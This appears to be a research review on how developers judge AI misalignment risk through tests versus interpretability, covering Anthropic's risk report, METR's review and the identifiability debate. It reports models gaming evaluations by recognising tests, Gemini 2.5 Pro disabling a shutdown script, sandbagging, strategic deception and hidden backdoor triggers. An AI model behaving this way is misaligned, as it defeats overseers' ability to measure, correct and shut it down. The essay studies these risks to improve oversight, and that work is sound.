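Most of the argument is therefore about why the mechanism would be improbable even before a search. This is reasonable, since a low prior can compensate for a weak search, but the three claims about the prior overlap, so a developer can't treat them as independent evidence. The conclusion also covers only "pervasive" misalignment. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

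*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in this report. METR published a review of that section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review was fairly brief and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers had less to work with than METR had in March. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

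Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. This argument doesn't require that the model has no deceptive mechanism, only that it could not do catastrophic damage with one. But the argument weakens as models improve, and it depends on measuring their capabilities correctly. A model that sandbagged would seem less dangerous than it was, so the argument still needs an absence claim, that the model has no strong hidden capabilities. Developers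 can test this by training the model on correct answers for tasks such as hacking challenges, where people can check the answers. This is much harder for open-ended work such as research, where a developer may have no ideal example to train on.

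## Whether success on tests can replace causal evidence

Nobody can fully explain how a large language model works, so developers judge most safety methods by how well they perform on tests. Some interpretability researchers think their field should use the same standard. Others think a good test result is weak evidence of how a method will perform in practice unless researchers also know why the method works.

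### Judging a method by what it achieves

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues defend the use of tests. They advise researchers to start from a real goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. Because future models can't be studied yet, researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model, where success would be a reason to think the goal was closer. For example, they could take a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test and try to suppress the difference. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

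The team came to this view partly through disappointment. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced activations. A perfect SAE would have been very useful, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would make possible. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that SAE probes would have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs, and this was mostly wrong. The team also thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach, because SAE errors persist, self-repair obscures the results of ablations, and current models work through long chains of reasoning and tool use. It still considers this work one reasonable bet among several, but wants people to judge it by practical results as well.

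The team's leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, because the model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for recognizing tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model, but they exposed a misleading test result.

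*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes another case, in which the team did not need to look inside the model. While solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This is causal evidence, since the team changed one thing and observed the effect, but it concerns the prompt rather than a component of the model. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers need causal evidence about a model's *internals*.

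Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can tune a method to the quirks of a proxy task. A lie detector could get a perfect score by recognizing explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They recommend that researchers keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the task without achieving the real goal, and test on different kinds of data.

A comment under the post raises a different objection, that important discoveries rarely come from plans whose benefits were predictable. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have foreseen how people would use their theories. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks more of them already do so than the value of the work justifies.

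### What a passed test leaves open

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out certain internal explanations, namely those under which the method would pass the test and then fail in use. Their argument relies on the idea of identifiability from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions allow only one value for it. Let $E$ be the set of explanations that fit everything researchers have observed, and let $q(e)$ be what explanation $e$ implies about how the method will perform in use. The performance is identifiable if

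$$q(e_1) = q(e_2) \quad \text{for all } e_1, e_2 \in E.$$

The evidence can leave several explanations open, as long as they all give the same answer. In Jayabahu's experiment, a perfect score on allies was consistent with the probe reading either the truth or the required answer. These two explanations predict different results when the model lies, so the score could not show how the probe would do in that case.

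What researchers can identify therefore depends on the tests they can run. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if every cheerful text in a dataset is about food, analyzing that dataset alone cannot establish whether a feature represents cheerfulness or food.

Joshi and colleagues think that theory can help by showing which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is wrong. Their example is a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. A theorem guarantees that, if certain assumptions hold, this variant recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, the theorem does not guarantee that the variant will separate them.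 A developer can check the pairs for this before deployment, instead of discovering the problem when a filter for angry messages starts blocking messages about politics.

The argument is logically sound, but it does not show that researchers need to know the mechanism. Jayabahu exposed the misleading probe by testing it on more varied examples, and the DeepMind team's advice to test on different data serves the same purpose. A theorem does not remove the uncertainty either, because somebody still has to check that its assumptions hold in deployment.

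Both sides cite the disappointing results of SAE probes on unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind takes these results to show that a proxy task can correct a mistaken belief, while Joshi and colleagues take them to show that the training data did not determine which features would carry over. But ordinary probes also lack a guarantee of identification and often did better, so a lack of identification cannot fully explain the results.

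The argument applies most strongly to explanations nobody has thought of. Varied tests exclude a bad explanation only if they happen to include a case where it fails, and researchers cannot deliberately include such a case for an explanation they have not considered.

### How much identification each task needs

Joshi and colleagues propose that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Let $c$ be a list of numbers measuring the concepts of interest, and let $h$ be the features a researcher has recovered from the model's activations.

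| Task | Least identification needed | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine: $h = Ac + b$, where $A$ is invertible | Features may mix all the concepts, provided that the mixing is linear and reversible |
| Steering | Blockwise | Features may mix related concepts with each other, but not with unrelated ones |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | Each feature must correspond to a single concept |

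Suppose $c_1$ is sentiment and $c_2$ is topic, and the recovered features are $h_1 = c_1 + c_2$ and $h_2 = c_1 - c_2$. A linear classifier can still read sentiment perfectly, because $c_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/2$. But raising $h_1$ by 2 while holding $h_2$ fixed raises both sentiment and topic by 1, so anyone who edits $h_1$ as if it were the sentiment feature will also change the topic.

The table is a proposal, not an experimental result. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question how weak identification can be and still be enough for reliable steering or editing. The table's requirement for editing may be too strict when researchers have labels. From labeled examples in which sentiment and topic vary separately, they could learn how the features mix, then change only sentiment by raising $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 1 each.

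The table and the evidence from probes both indicate that monitoring does not require causal sufficiency. According to the table, editing requires sufficiency and something close to specificity. The table does not cover removing a capability or showing that a mechanism is absent. Both depend on whether the model has other routes to the same behavior, and matching known features to concepts does not show whether it does.

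Identification also cannot replace necessity, sufficiency and completeness, because it concerns only whether a component represents what the researcher thinks it does. A feature could match a concept exactly and have no effect on the model's output. Passing both patching tests cannot replace identification either, because the whole residual stream passes them for every behaviour without identifying any concept.

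### How well published claims match their evidence

If papers often claim more than their methods can show, a developer cannot rely on their wording to decide what is safe. Joshi and colleagues found that about half of 186 claims can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. This seems to confirm that the problem is common, but the figure depends on who judges the claims.

Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation with human oversight. It placed each claim's method and wording on Pearl's ladder and recorded a gap if the wording was on a higher rung than the method. It found a gap in 53.5 percent of the 185 claims it could score. The figure was 47 percent without the gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Gaps were most common in papers that searched for circuits, at an average of 64 percent of claims, and least common in applied papers, at 35 percent.

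Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims from fixed instructions. DeepSeek V3 found gaps in 34 percent of the claims, Claude Opus 4.5 in 42 percent this time, and Mistral Large in 66 percent. Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance that agreement should exceed 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.66 for the methods but only 0.56 for the wording. Even these scores may overstate how reliable the classifications are, because the models learned from overlapping text and may share misunderstandings.

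The coding rules are also debatable. They place "encodes" on the highest rung, but the same paper's checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The rules could therefore assign the largest possible gap to a researcher who used a probe and followed the checklist. They also ignore qualifications such as "may encode". Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could understand the wording, not whether the findings were correct. The survey therefore supports caution in reading interpretability papers, but not a precise estimate of how often they overclaim.

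Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. For example, conclusions from activation patching depend on the patch not activating a dormant pathway. They want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions in a separate section, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption were false. Economists already do something similar when they estimate the effect of a policy without an experiment.

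None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's main audit had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some assumptions. In five, the researchers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where one would not appear. The main evidence is therefore the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and only one person coded.

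Researchers may have tested an assumption even if their paper has no section on it. Lin and Liu record no test that could have falsified the claims about GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues had tested whether that circuit was complete and reported subsets on which it failed badly. Clearer statements of assumptions would have made that test easier to find, which is a good reason to adopt the proposal even if the audit is too harsh.

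### Other ways of matching evidence to use

The idea that different uses need different evidence is older than this dispute. In *What's Your Use Case?*, Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023) observed that users of an interpretation may be unable or unwilling to work through a detailed causal account of a model. They used the causal ladder to divide the broad goal of mechanistic explanation into smaller claims, each with its own method of evaluation. Someone who needs only one of those claims can then test it without establishing the others.

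Barez and colleagues start from the application and list the qualities that matter most for it.

| Application | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a model in use | Scalability and robustness |
| Auditing a model before release | Recall and realistic cases |
| Shaping capabilities during training | Robust presence or absence of the capability |
| Editing knowledge | Precision and generalization |
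| Steering | Precision and low computing cost |
| Checking whether a model's stated reasoning is genuine | Fine-grained analysis |

The survey's priorities mostly describe how well a method has to work, and they do not include necessity, sufficiency or completeness. The list fits much of the evidence on the four uses, but it sets no minimum levels, so a developer could agree with the whole list and still not know whether a particular model is ready for release.

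Barez and colleagues also recommend choosing a research approach to suit the goal. They consider the pragmatic approach best for immediate safety measures, and the ambitious approach, which tries to understand a model completely, best for eventually guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. They rate the ambitious approach as more robust to deception but much less scalable to large models.

Regulators might demand more than either approach can now provide. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets out eight requirements for audits of systems that give medical, legal or financial advice. Experts in the relevant profession would define what counts as safe, and technical auditors would find and check the circuits involved. The auditors would then have to explain the circuits in the profession's terms, estimate how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and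 verify that any correction lasts and has acceptable side effects. Current methods cannot yet meet two of the requirements, which are to find circuits automatically in large models and to translate them faithfully into the profession's terms with measured coverage.

Researchers can also combine causal evidence with demanding tests. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers use a claimed mechanism to make predictions about new networks before seeing the results, then intervene on the mechanism, then check the claim under different conditions without adjusting the method. He applied this to small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The blind predictions had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks, but 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds he had set in advance. This suggests that the procedure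 can reject plausible claims, although he has not yet shown that it works for large language models.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

Some critics think the search for mechanisms was a mistake from the start. One researcher, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems, commented in response to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the change of course was entirely foreseeable. The researcher linked to the article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* and blamed the field's long enthusiasm partly on deference to a few admired people.

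Substantial evidence supports this pessimism. Barez and colleagues note that any simple account of a network must leave something out, and that it is hard to measure how much the missing part matters. Even partial accounts require a lot of computation. Training the features for attribution graphs can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues also cite research in which AI agents that audit other models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading activations. Money and staff time spent on such tools are not available for ordinary tests, safety training or monitoring.

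Even careful explanations of small networks can be wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same mechanism. This should have been an easy case, because the networks had learned a well-defined mathematical task. A third paper found that both explanations were partly right. Lan and colleagues want a public system in which researchers can add replications, criticisms and failed experiments after publication.

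Behavioural methods have limits too. Barez and colleagues point out that a tester who finds a jailbreak that works still does not know why the safeguard failed or how to fix it. Behavioural tests can also miss a hidden trigger, as with the insecure-code model. Barez and colleagues concede that better training might eventually make such failures rare enough that nobody needs to look inside the model, but they expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

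This reply is a better argument for looking inside models than for searching for complete mechanisms. The classifier that detected the insecure-code trigger was a simple probe, and the steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 required little understanding of the model. The critics' case is much stronger against full reverse-engineering than against simple tools like these.

### When tests are enough

How much a developer can rely on tests depends partly on whether people can see and correct failures. If a filter for personal data misses a name in a message, a reviewer can notice the mistake and add it to the training examples. Each visible failure also rules out an explanation that earlier tests had left open, so the filter is still being tested while it is in use. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot correct failures this way and has to try the strongest practical attacks before release.

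Tests are also less reliable if the model may recognize them and behave differently. Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent tests and sees no misbehaviour. With 95 percent confidence, the rate of misbehaviour under test is at most about $3/n$. If the rate in use could exceed the rate under test by as much as $\delta$, then

$$p_{\text{use}} \le \frac{3}{n} + \delta.$$

With 3,000 clean tests, the first term is 0.1 percent. Further tests of the same kind reduce that term but leave $\delta$ unchanged. If the steered result for Sonnet 4.5 is a fair estimate of its behaviour when it did not recognize a test, $\delta$ could be as large as 8 percentage points in similar situations. The developer would then learn almost nothing more from running 30,000 tests instead of 3,000.

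The table applies both considerations to four decisions.

| | Model unlikely to behave differently under test | Model may behave differently under test |
|---|---|---|
| **People can see and correct failures** | Filtering personal data: realistic tests and continued checks are enough | Using an agent whose work people check: test results may be too optimistic, but use reveals the difference |
| **Failures are hidden or irreversible** | Publishing a model after unlearning: tests must include the strongest affordable attacks | Letting a model run other software unsupervised: ordinary tests are not enough |

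The pragmatic position is most convincing in the top left cell, and the demand for internal evidence is most convincing in the bottom right. Even in the bottom right, the evidence need not be a complete mechanism. For Sonnet 4.5, it was enough to change one representation and repeat the tests. But interpreting the 8 percent figure requires the causal claim that the steering stopped the model from recognizing tests and did not cause misbehaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this work. The best example of the pragmatic approach therefore relies on some of the evidence that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

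For strategic deception, developers may not have a good proxy task, because researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive. When the available tasks are very limited, the DeepMind team usually advises waiting until more capable models make better tasks possible. This is reasonable for researchers choosing a project, but a developer who has to decide now how much freedom to give a model can only limit what the model can do without supervision.
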